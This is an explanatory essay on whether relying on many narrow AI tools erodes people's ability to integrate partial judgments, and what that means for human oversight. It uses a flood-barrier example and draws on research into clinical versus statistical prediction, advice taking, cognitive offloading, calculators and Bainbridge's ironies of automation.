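# Does relying on many AI tools weaken people's ability to combine judgments?

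## What is the worry, and what does combining judgments involve?

People increasingly make decisions with the help of several AI tools, each of which does one limited job. A planner might get a cost estimate from one program and a legal opinion from another. Such a tool is a *scoped assistant*, which answers within its task and has no responsibility for the decision as a whole. The person using the tools still has to do the *integration*, which means combining the partial answers into one decision. The worry is that relying on such tools for years weakens people's ability to integrate. If so, it would harm human oversight of AI as well as individual decisions, because oversight (people's ability to understand, question, correct and stop what AI systems do) depends partly on the same ability.

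Suppose a city official must decide whether to approve a flood barrier. She consults five AI assistants, one each for hydrology, cost, law, ecology and public opinion. According to the hydrology assistant, the barrier will hold back the flood the city plans for, and according to the cost assistant, it fits the budget. The other three find no obstacle, so she approves it. But the hydrology answer assumed a barrier 4 metres high and the cost answer assumed one of 3.5 metres, and she never asked any tool to compare the two answers.

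Both answers are correct, but they assume different heights. The barrier holds if it is 4 metres high, and the city can pay for it if it is 3.5 metres high. She approved a barrier that holds and that the city can pay for, but nothing in the five reports shows that such a barrier exists. Five specialists could each check one report, however carefully, and find nothing wrong, because the mistake can only be found by comparing the two reports that assume different heights.

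### The steps of integration

Finding that kind of fault is one part of integration, which has roughly six steps. First, the official chooses what to ask. Picking five topics commits her to a view of what matters about a flood barrier, and the wording of her requests also affects the answers. If she had written "4 metres" into every request, the mismatch could not have arisen. Then she weighs the answers by judging how reliable each one is and how much it matters. She can get one of these judgments right and the other wrong. A poll of three hundred residents, for example, may be reliable but still matter little against a legal bar.

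She also has to spot errors that several answers share, which are hard to notice because the answers agree. If the hydrology, cost and ecology assistants all use the same outdated survey of the riverbed, their answers will be consistent, but on any point that depends on the survey, the three provide about as much evidence as one. Conflicts are also hard to spot here, although disagreement is usually visible. A flood level and a sum of money do not contradict each other on the page, so she has to trace both back to an assumption about height to see the conflict.

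Gaps are harder still, because there is nothing on the page to notice. For example, the barrier may send more water to the next town downstream, which none of her five topics covers. Finally, she has to stop asking questions and commit to approving the plan, refusing it or sending it back. This should count as a separate step, because someone can do the other five well and never decide, or do them badly and decide anyway.

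A machine could do some of this. A good language model, given the five reports and asked whether they describe the same barrier, would very probably answer in seconds, but the official didn't think to ask. A *general assistant*, a single AI system that handles the parts of a problem and also combines them, might have raised the question unprompted, but then she would have done much less of the integration herself.

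### Many bounded tools, with people in charge

The idea of many limited AI tools working under human direction owes much to K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that AI research and development produces services, whereas writers on AI risk had mostly imagined advanced AI as one powerful agent with goals of its own. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, counts an AI system as a service if it performs a particular task with limits on its output, resources and running time. A large enough collection of services, including some that build new ones, could in principle perform any task without any one system doing everything.

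Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, tend to go to machines because speed decides the outcome. Strategic decisions leave more time and carry higher stakes, and he argues that a system able to make them excellently could also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He wants advisory systems to set out the costs, benefits and risks of each option, because people's preferences do not reduce to one known and consistent formula. In research, he distinguishes participation (acting inside the process), guidance (setting objectives and assessing results) and monitoring (watching for trouble and stepping in). He thinks people could give up participation in basic AI research while keeping guidance and monitoring. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps the same division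 of labour, in which AI systems generate competing plans and humans choose among them with advice from other AI systems that identify problems and clarify trade-offs.

All of this assumes that the person at the top can choose well. Drexler describes a decision maker under time pressure who scans a menu of presumably excellent options and makes "a quick, gut choice". That is fine if the options are excellent. But if one of them is the barrier that holds at one height and is affordable only at another, a gut choice won't reveal the problem. Drexler's model does not leave all the combining to people, since some services coordinate others and AI critics examine proposals before a human sees them. He also recognizes that people are fallible, and warns about seductive and addictive services, advice that wins customers because it is appealing, and systems that give people what they only think they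 want. But these warnings concern what people want and what sways them. He says little about whether people can combine five sound reports.

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, objected early on, in a comment on Shah's summary, that Drexler gave "only 3 short paragraphs out of hundreds of pages" to what Dai calls human safety problems, the ways people are unreliable parts of the system. Dai would rather ask how to design humans and AI together to minimize total risk. Shah answered that services could help here too, for instance by considering people's blind spots. Dai asked how anyone would build such a service, given how little past data bears on unprecedented technology and how easily a narrow tool would miss what is new about it. Shah had no detailed answer and was relying on the general trend of AI managing increasingly complex tasks. Progress over the past seven years has supported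 that trend, but a tool that can find a blind spot helps only if people are using it when the blind spot matters.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) argued that getting bounded modules to perform well together on a new task seems to require a broad understanding of the world, and that many complex tasks do not split cleanly. His example was his own essay, which he could write only by keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. Ngo was describing an AI system that oversees the modules, but the official has the same job. He also doubted that she would keep it, writing that once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's advice, there is no reason to have the chief executive.

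None of these writers argues that people lose the ability to combine judgments through lack of practice. Dai does expect AI to make human weaknesses worse, but by changing people's circumstances faster than their judgment can adapt. The argument from practice needs a further premise, which Drexler's *Framework* contains. He observes that learning and doing are intertwined in humans but separate in today's AI, because developers train a model before deploying it, and a frozen model doesn't modify itself as it performs. He makes the point to show that AI can be stable. But the same difference suggests that a person who has not compared two conflicting reports for a year may have become worse at it, even though a translation service would work as before after a year of disuse.

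### Three claims and the evidence each would need

Someone who blames AI tools for the official's mistake could mean that five reports overloaded her, that she trusts tools too much, or that she has lost a skill through years of using them. These claims are independent and need different evidence.

If the trouble is overload, her ability is intact, and she would have caught the mismatch with only two reports or another afternoon. An experimenter could test for this in a single session by keeping the problem fixed, varying the number of tools or the time available, and checking whether errors rise with the load and disappear when it is reduced.

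*Overreliance* means accepting a tool's answer when it is wrong. The flood barrier example is not a case of it, because each answer was right on its own assumptions. It would be one if the hydrology assistant had misread a river gauge and the official had passed the figure on. To measure overreliance, an experimenter plants wrong answers among right ones, counts how often people accept the wrong ones, and compares that with how often similar people make the same mistake with no tool. Without the comparison, a high rate of acceptance may show only that the problem was hard. Even a clear result doesn't show whether the tool has changed anyone, since the official may trust it too much when she uses it and still reason well without it.

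The claim of lasting loss matters most over decades and is the hardest to establish. Medical educators have supplied many of the terms for it. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) distinguish *deskilling*, the loss of skills a person had already acquired, from *never-skilling*, the failure to develop essential skills at all. They list both separately from automation bias, their term for overreliance. An official with twenty years of experience in planning hearings could suffer deskilling, while her successor, who has never approved anything without AI assistants, is at risk of never-skilling.

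To show deskilling, researchers need to test the same people before and after a period of using the tools, alongside a comparison group who kept practising, because people also age and change jobs. With never-skilling, there is no earlier skill to measure, so researchers need to compare learners who trained with the tools to learners who trained without them. In both cases, they must test people without the tools, and should test them again after a little practice to distinguish a lasting loss from rustiness that wears off in an afternoon.

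Such evidence is scarce even in medicine. In a review of AI and skill loss among doctors, Natali and colleagues (2025) find no systematic evidence on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs, and they note that it is hard to measure because it is gradual and often imperceptible. They also think doctors could instead spend more of their time validating AI outputs and integrating AI recommendations into patient care. Integration would then be a larger part of the job, and losing the ability to do it would be more harmful.

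### Why good results with a tool do not settle the matter

People can decide well with their tools even when their own skills have declined. Suppose the official alone catches a share *h* of the conflicts between reports, an automated checker catches a share *t*, and the two miss things independently. Together they catch 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *t*). If the checker catches 90 per cent and she catches 60 per cent, together they catch 96 per cent. If her share falls to 20 per cent, they still catch 92 per cent. She has lost two thirds of her ability, but the joint result has fallen by only four percentage points, which an ordinary audit could easily miss. When the checker is unavailable, the city now catches 20 per cent of conflicts instead of 60.

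The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A strong tool hides whether its user is skilled, so *unaided performance*, how well someone does a task once the tool is gone, has to be measured directly. OnlineMedEd, a medical-education company, reports that a 2026 framework in *Nature Medicine* uses the term "false proficiency" for the extreme case among trainees, meaning competence that looks real until the AI is taken away.

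If a researcher removed all five scoped assistants, the official would have to do her own hydrology, and she would fail for reasons unrelated to integration. A fair test leaves her the parts and removes only the help with combining them. For example, the researcher could give her five memos from human experts, with a conflict planted between two of them and a topic missing, and have nobody point out either problem. Studies of whether people can still do the component tasks alone measure something different, and applying their results to integration requires an argument.

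### The chain from delegation to oversight

The worry is that people delegate thinking to AI tools, so they get less practice at combining judgments, become worse at it, and therefore become worse at overseeing AI. Any of these steps might not happen.

Delegating work to AI tools does not necessarily reduce practice at combining judgments. The official who handed over hydrology still combines the reports herself, and she might even get more practice now that she has five to reconcile instead of two. She is more likely to lose practice if she also hands over the combining, either to a general assistant or to a *coordinating agent*, an AI system that divides work among other AI systems and combines their results. Drexler (2025), in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, expects a development of this sort, writing that in the emerging ecosystem "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". Delegation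 may also weaken the official's ability indirectly. Doing rough flood estimates herself would teach her that everything depends on the height, and she would then look for it in the reports. Without that experience, she might combine reports every day and still not know which assumptions to compare.

Whether less practice weakens her ability to combine judgments depends on how fast the skill fades, and the six steps may fade at different rates. It also depends on how much the practice was teaching her. A barrier that is too low looks fine until a flood comes, so she may have approved several without learning anything about her own judgment.

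The last link, from weaker integration to weaker oversight, holds only where oversight needs a person who can combine judgments. If automated checks reliably catch mismatched assumptions, a person's weakness at integration does little harm, which was the substance of Shah's answer to Dai. Law and official guidance assume a capable human. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight, but AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* points out that Article 14 does not examine how AI shapes the decisions of the humans involved. The physician Samir Grover, writing about medical training, thinks some never-skilling is almost certain and often harmless, and that we should be asking which skills people can let go and which they must keep at a baseline for safety. For integration, the answer depends largely on whether anyone without the skill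 could tell that an automated check had failed.

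## How well do people combine judgments without AI?

How much people could lose by relying on AI tools depends on how well they combined judgments before. Psychologists have studied part of this ability since the 1950s, mostly by giving experts several pieces of information about a case and asking for one prediction. Simple formulas usually matched or beat the experts. People may therefore have been weak in at least this part of the ability before they used AI, which would leave them less to lose.

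### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed studies comparing two ways of predicting outcomes such as how well a student would do. In clinical prediction, an expert looks at the test scores and other facts and forms an overall judgment. In statistical prediction, a form of *mechanical combination*, a fixed rule combines the facts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes found no study in which clinical judgment did better than statistical prediction when both used the same information.

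One of his examples came from the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where a committee rated applicants and the faculty later rated the students who got in. A formula using test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college had a correlation of .38 with the later ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The committee's ratings had a correlation of .19. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the committee's figure comes from only 23 students, and because the committee had already turned away the applicants it rated lowest, which probably made its ratings look less predictive than they were.

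The general result holds beyond that one department. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, roughly half, the two performed about equally well.

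The formulas outperformed even judges with long experience. This suggests that years of practice had not taught the experts to weigh information especially well. If so, people who practice less because they rely on AI should lose little of this skill.

### Choosing the cues and adding them up

More surprisingly, Dawes found that the formula can be very crude. Regression, the usual statistical method, uses past cases to work out how much weight to give each piece of information, or cue. Dawes also tried giving every cue the same weight. He put the cues on a common scale by measuring how many standard deviations each case lay above or below the average on each cue, made sure that a higher number always pointed to a better outcome, and added the numbers up.

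He gives the example of two applicants, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. If the standard deviation is 70 points for the test and 0.3 for grades (both figures are invented), the first applicant is 1 standard deviation ahead on the test and about 1.3 behind on grades, so the second is slightly ahead overall. Few people reading the two files would make that conversion, and without it they have no principled way to compare 70 test points with 0.4 grade points.

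Dawes compared the methods on several data sets. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes. Those in the regression column come from tests on cases that were not used to set the weights.

| Prediction | Human judges (average) | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 29 clinical psychologists | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades, 80 Illinois students as judges | .33 | .60 | .57 |
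| The same grades, 41 Oregon students as judges | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .48 | .38 |

Dawes found that the averages hid hardly any outstanding judges. Only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat regression. In another study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74 per cent of the time on average, whereas predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right for 80 per cent of the firms.

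Equal weights can beat regression because regression needs a lot of data. Dawes estimated that it needs at least 15 or 20 cases per cue. With fewer, it fits chance patterns in the sample. The exact weights also matter less than one would expect. If two cues *X* and *Y* are unrelated, the totals *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of .80, even though they give more weight to different cues.

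Human judges erred partly because they were inconsistent. When researchers worked out the weights a judge seemed to be using and applied them mechanically, the resulting formula usually predicted better than the judge did, presumably because it treated like cases alike. Dawes then tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each cue (whether it raised or lowered the prediction), and on average these did about as well as the weights taken from the judges. The judges had added very little beyond knowing which cues to use and the direction of each.

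A study of Hodgkin's disease by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, separates the ability to assess individual pieces of information from the ability to combine them. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each, and rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when a regression combined them. Dawes concluded that people are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it".

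Dawes uses "integrating" more narrowly than this report does, to mean turning a list of cues into one overall judgment. The wider sense also includes selecting the cues, since that resembles the city official's choice of topics. Dawes's evidence therefore suggests that people are fairly good at choosing what to ask but poor at weighing the answers.

### Taking advice

The judges in those studies combined facts about a case, whereas someone who consults AI tools combines other parties' conclusions. Psychologists study this separately, in judge-advisor experiments. In a typical one, reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then went through the questions again. For each one, a computer showed them their first estimate beside one picked at random from the answers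 of fifty similar students, and they gave a final estimate. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, and they never saw the correct dates.

The main measure is the weight given to the advice. If *i* is the initial estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final estimate, the weight is

|*f* − *i*| / |*a* − *i*|

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. In Yaniv's sample question about the canal, the first estimate is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. A student who settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advisor, a weight of 0.27.

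That was also the average weight in the experiment. The advisors were about as accurate as the students, so an average weight near 0.5 would have made sense, but 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less weight than that. Those who knew more history gave it less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33), so the students had some sense of how good their own estimates were.

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) points out that the weights people give to advice often cluster around three values, because some people keep their own estimate, some switch to the advisor's and some compromise. An average weight can hide this pattern. Yaniv's results were also spread out, with a weight of 0.3 or less in 58 per cent of answers and 0.7 or more in 22 per cent, so much of the time people were choosing one estimate over the other.

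Choosing one of two estimates instead of averaging them is often a mistake. If one person guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1830 and another guesses 1905, they are off by 39 and 36 years, because it opened in 1869. The average of their guesses, 1867.5, is off by a year and a half. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, call it bracketing when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. The average is then off by half the difference between the two errors, which is always less than the average error. If both estimates fall on the same side, the average is off by the average error. Averaging therefore never does worse than picking one of the two at random would do on average, and it does better whenever the estimates bracket the truth. Larrick and Soll argue that many people misunderstand what averaging does for accuracy.

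Choosing one advisor's judgment can be more accurate than averaging two if one advisor is much better and the person can tell which. Soll and Larrick (2009) modelled when this happens and found that averaging was more effective across a wide range of common situations. People in their studies still tended to choose, and most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) note in *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that, with larger panels, picking out the best judges helps only when there is enough data on past performance to identify them reliably.

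Poor weighting added little error in Yaniv's experiment. Seeing the advice cut the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv calculated that if the students had given the advice more weight, closer to the best average value, the error would have fallen by only another 3 to 6 per cent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all, which fits Dawes's finding that exact weights matter little. On yes-or-no questions, though, people can't move part of the way towards the advice, and ignoring good advice does more harm. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten sets of data on such decisions and found that when an AI system was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people switched in only 34 per cent of cases.

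Unlike Yaniv's students, the official has no flood estimate of her own to defend, which helps her. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining estimates from others, even with the same feedback about how accurate each source had been. Yaniv had argued that people prefer their own view because they know their own reasons and not the advisor's, but Soll and Mannes tested that explanation and found it inadequate. Whatever the cause, an official who asks several tools for a flood level should be less prone to this bias than one who has already worked out a figure. If she has already decided that the city needs a barrier, I expect the bias to return when she reads the reports.

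### When advisors make the same mistakes

Averaging works best when the advisors' errors are unrelated. Suppose that *k* advisors answer the same question, that each one's error has variance *s*², and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is *ks*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rs*², with one term for the advisors taken singly and one for the pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the error variance of the average:

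*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

If five advisors' errors each have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated, the variance of their average is 100/5 = 20, and its standard deviation is about 4.5. If the errors have a correlation *r* of 0.6, the variance is 100 × (0.6 + 0.08) = 68, and the standard deviation is about 8.2. The average of these five advisors is then about as accurate as the average of one and a half independent ones. Adding more advisors hardly helps, because averaging does not reduce the error they share. Even with a thousand advisors, the standard deviation would be about 7.7.

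Shared errors also pull the answers closer together, which makes them look more reliable than they are. With *r* at 0.6, the standard deviation among the five answers is typically about 6.3, compared with 10 when the errors are unrelated. Someone who assumed that the advisors were independent would divide 6.3 by the square root of 5 and expect the average to be off by about 2.8, when the true figure is 8.2. With unrelated errors, the same calculation would correctly give 4.5. She would therefore be more confident when the errors are shared, even though the average is less accurate.

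AI tools can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Two assistants with different names may run on the same language model, or on models trained on much the same text, and they may look up the same documents, such as the outdated riverbed survey. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Jack Soll says that estimates bracket the truth only if the people making them have different perspectives and use different information and training. The correlation of 0.6 above is only an illustration, and the real value will vary with the tools and the question. In a 2026 experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better*, the advisors were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases. People who consulted a small panel of them did better than people who consulted one, but larger panels brought no further gain.

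Some errors are shared because a case is hard. Berger and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong and a first person was right, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with the first only 47 per cent of the time. Using different tools or adding a human therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. The official also cannot work out *r* from a single set of answers. She needs to know where the answers came from or have a record of the tools' past errors.

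### Where the formulas stop working

Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. In his example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but any sensible person would see at once that the injury outweighs everything else and disregard the prediction.

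People are too ready to think they have found an exception that justifies overruling a formula. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although it had done better than clinicians. He also warns that making an exception for a weak applicant with a special talent means rejecting someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. An official who may overrule a formula needs to recognize real exceptions and otherwise follow it.

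Regression needs many similar cases, a record of how they turned out and a fixed list of cues. A city that builds one flood barrier in fifty years has neither the cases nor the record. To use equal weights, someone only has to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes argues that equal weights can help even in a single decision where people disagree about the aims.

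In 1974, the Denver police wanted a bullet that would more reliably stop someone from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the proposed bullet caused worse injuries. Two psychologists, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and got three criteria: stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

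Most of the progress came from separating what a bullet should do from what each bullet does, two questions that both sides had mixed together. Adding up the ratings contributed the least. The equal weights were also not neutral, because the ratings for serious injury and for risk to bystanders were almost identical across bullets, and counting them separately gave that one concern about two thirds of the total weight. That may have been the right balance, but it was a choice about values, and the formula made it easy to overlook.

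The flood barrier example shows a different limit. If the official had scored each of her five reports and added the scores, the barrier would have got full marks because every report was favourable. The total would not have shown that two of the reports were based on different heights. She could have added "both reports use the same height" to the list of cues, but only if she had already thought to check it.

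People can therefore use formulas for much of the weighing when cases repeat and someone records the outcomes. The formulas can also account for errors the tools share if the tools have a track record. People still have to choose the questions, decide which aims matter, trace answers to their sources when there is no track record, find conflicts and gaps, and commit to a decision. Dawes's evidence that people combine information badly is little guide to how well they find conflicts and gaps, because the experimenters had already chosen the cues and made sure that they all described the same case.

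## What happens to a mental skill when a tool takes over the task?

People have always reduced their mental work by writing shopping lists or counting on their fingers. Psychologists call this *cognitive offloading*. Most research on it concerns memory, which is only a small part of combining judgments. The closest evidence on combining judgments comes from airline cockpits, where computers have done part of the pilots' mental work for decades.

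### Why people offload

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as physical action that reduces the mental effort a task takes, such as tilting your head to read a sideways label or setting a phone to remind you of an appointment. In their account, whether people offload depends largely on how they judge their own thinking. People offload when they expect to do better with the aid than without it, or to do as well with less effort.

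Her expectation may be wrong. *Offloading items from memory* describes earlier experiments in which people with poorer memories offloaded more. People who rated their memories as poor also offloaded more, even when confidence was unrelated to how well people remembered.

Still, offloading often helps. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, participants saved the most difficult items and scored higher by using the saved copies. But Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) note in *Get the unbalance right* that people tend to offload more than they need to, and that they do it more if they have recently been free to offload.

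An official who doubts that she can reconcile five reports will tend to ask a general AI assistant to do it, even if her doubt is unjustified. Once she stops reconciling reports herself, she no longer finds out how well she can do it.

### How people could end up worse off

Relying on a tool can leave someone worse at a task when the tool is gone, in at least three ways. She may never have learned the material because the tool stored it for her. She may have lost a skill she once had because she stopped practising it. Or she may still have the skill but expect the task to be easier, so she gives up sooner or looks for a shortcut that no longer exists. She needs to go back and read in the first case, practise in the second, and perhaps only persist for an hour in the third.

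Cash, Kelly, Macnamara and Risko expect learned skills, such as algebra or flying an aeroplane, to decay without practice, but they expect basic abilities, such as attention and working memory (the capacity to hold a few things in mind while using them), mostly to survive. Dolan (2026) reports on their review in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* Combining judgments requires both. The official uses working memory to keep two reports in mind at once, but she has to learn that engineers and accountants often assume different designs. If Cash and her colleagues are right, years of delegation would threaten that learned knowledge much more than her working memory.

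### Memory lost and memory freed

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested the first kind of loss. They gave 172 students a tablet showing a pattern of 12 pictures to copy into an empty grid. The students couldn't see the pattern and their copy at the same time, so they could either memorize several pictures at a time or keep switching back to look. For half of them, the pattern took two seconds to open. The delay made these students rely more on memory. They opened each pattern 2.3 times on average, compared with 3.6 times for students with no delay.

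The students with no delay took 49 seconds per pattern, compared with 55 for the others (not counting the delay itself), and made no more errors than the others did. All the students then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had looked more often put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those who had looked less often.

In a third experiment, with another 172 students, Grinschgl and her colleagues made some students copy one picture at a time, the most offloading the task allowed. Those who weren't warned about the later test placed only 1.8 pictures correctly. Those who knew about it placed 4.2, close to the 4.7 and 5.2 placed by students who had copied as they liked. Offloading did not prevent people from learning if they had a reason to learn. However, the students who knew about the test spent about ten seconds longer on each pattern than the others who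 had to copy one picture at a time, so they lost the time that offloading would have saved.

These students lost memories of particular pictures, not an ability, but such memories matter for combining judgments. The official can look up the height in the hydrology report whenever she likes, so she has no reason to memorize it. But if she doesn't remember it when she reads the cost report, nothing will prompt her to look it up.

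Offloading can also help memory. In Stone and Storm's *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning* (revised 2015), 20 students studied a list of ten words on a computer, either saved the file or closed it without saving, and then studied a second list. They recalled 43 per cent of the second list when they had saved the first, and 33 per cent when they had not. Presumably they stopped trying to remember the words they had saved, which left more attention for the new ones.

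Two follow-up experiments support that explanation. In one, the computer repeatedly failed to reopen saved files, and students recalled 35 per cent of the second list whether or not they had saved the first. In the other, the first list had only two words, and saving it again made no difference, presumably because two words are easy to remember anyway. Flusberg and Ramos (2018), in *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, repeated the first experiment with 50 students, using paper lists that the students either put in a folder or shredded. Students remembered 3.9 words from the second list after filing the first and 3.3 after shredding it. The effect was smaller than on the computer but still clear, so it does not depend on digital storage.

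These results are the strongest argument for scoped assistants. An official who trusts her files can give each report her full attention. But nobody in these experiments had to compare the two lists. If she puts the hydrology report out of her mind while she reads the cost report, she may understand the cost report better and still be less likely to notice that the two assume different heights. She can keep the benefit and avoid that risk by writing the main assumptions of every report on one page before she reads any report closely, which is also a form of offloading.

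### Losing an aid after getting used to it

Florean and her colleagues studied planning, which is closer to integration than memorizing words is. Participants had to find the shortest route across a map through eight places, ignoring ten others and obeying two rules about the order of visits. In the first experiment, 137 students planned routes on six maps, either with a pen to mark the map or without one. Later they planned routes on some maps with a pen and on others without one.

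Students who lost the pen took about 70 seconds longer per map, whereas students who gained it saved only about 30. Losing the pen also lengthened their routes, from an average of 9–11 per cent longer than the best route anyone found to 16–18 per cent longer.

A second experiment, with 167 students online, replaced the pen with aids printed on the map, such as highlighted destinations. In the second half, students who had aids only in the first half took about 260 seconds per map, compared with 218 for students who never had them. Their routes were also longer, at 18 per cent above the best route compared with 14 per cent, but that difference could easily be chance.

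The never-aided group's extra practice at planning without aids may not explain its better results. Students who began without aids averaged about 216 seconds on their first maps, with routes about 12 per cent above the best. Taken at face value, this means practising with aids left people worse at unaided planning than complete beginners. However, Florean and her colleagues did not test this comparison, and the two halves used different maps.

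The researchers think the aids change people's method as well as the amount of work. With the destinations highlighted, people can see a rough loop and adjust it. Without highlighting, they have to find the places, remember them and build the route piece by piece. Students who had learned the visual method may have kept trying to use it after it stopped working. Those with better working memory adapted more easily.

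Expectations may also have played a part. Students who had lost the aids rated the unaided maps as harder than the never-aided group did (5.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.7) and said the maps took more effort. The experiment can't show whether these students used the wrong method or were discouraged by the extra work. It also took most people less than an hour, so it can't show whether the loss lasts. The results do suggest that an official whose general assistant fails one morning may at first do worse than someone who never had one, even if she would recover within days.

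### The case of the calculator

People who doubt that AI will weaken thinking often point to school calculators, which many parents and teachers expected to ruin children's arithmetic. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis that pooled 79 research reports on calculators in schools. They found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils could even improve theirs. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to hinder average pupils in developing basic skills.

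In 2003, Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of pupils who used calculators in lessons. Their calculation and problem solving improved when they could also use calculators in tests. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had held back their skills.

Only the tests without calculators show what the pupils could do themselves. Those results are reassuring, but the conditions were favourable, since schools went on teaching arithmetic by hand and teachers decided when calculators were used. The fourth-grade result may be a mild case of never-skilling, in which the calculator arrived while children were still learning the procedures it performs.

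A calculator also leaves much of the thinking to its user, who still chooses the operation, enters the numbers and judges whether the answer makes sense. If a pupil has to share 240 sweets among 15 children and multiplies instead of dividing, the calculator returns the correct product, 3,600, and she has to notice that no child can get more sweets than there are. In this respect a calculator resembles a scoped assistant, and the studies give some reason to think that handing over a narrow step need not harm the reasoning around it. They don't test the effect of a general assistant that reads the problem and returns "16 each".

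The studies provide much less evidence about adults. Ellington called for more research on whether pupils keep their skills after the teaching ends. Many adults who have not done long division for thirty years would probably struggle with it, but this rarely matters because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong, and a rough estimate is enough to catch most typing mistakes. There is no comparably reliable machine for combining judgments, and no quick estimate that would show a topic had been left out.

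### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about automation and expert skill in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote mainly about operators of industrial plants, but also drew on aviation. She argued that designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only what they understand well enough, so they leave the operator the rest, which usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

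To take over from the machine, the operator needs skills that she no longer uses. Physical control gets worse without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. She also needs to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Finally, she needs to know what the plant is doing now, but someone called to an emergency has little time to find out. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for the process.

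The operator is also most likely to take over when something has gone wrong, so she faces an unusual problem that takes more skill than normal operation. She cannot prepare by watching closely, either. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails.

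She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most investment in operator training. She added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and that their successors will not have those skills.

Bainbridge combined existing findings about skill, memory and attention into an argument, without reporting a new experiment. The argument's strength depends on its assumption that a person must eventually take over. Some of it fits the city official poorly, because her decision about the flood barrier can wait a week while she rereads the reports, whereas problems with a chemical reaction or an aircraft can't. If an agent had been reconciling her reports and alerted her that it could not reconcile the latest five, she would have time to rebuild her understanding of the problem.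 Her task is harder if the agent misses a conflict and doesn't alert her. She then has to find the fault while everything appears normal, and extra time doesn't help because she has no reason to use it.

### Airline pilots without their computers

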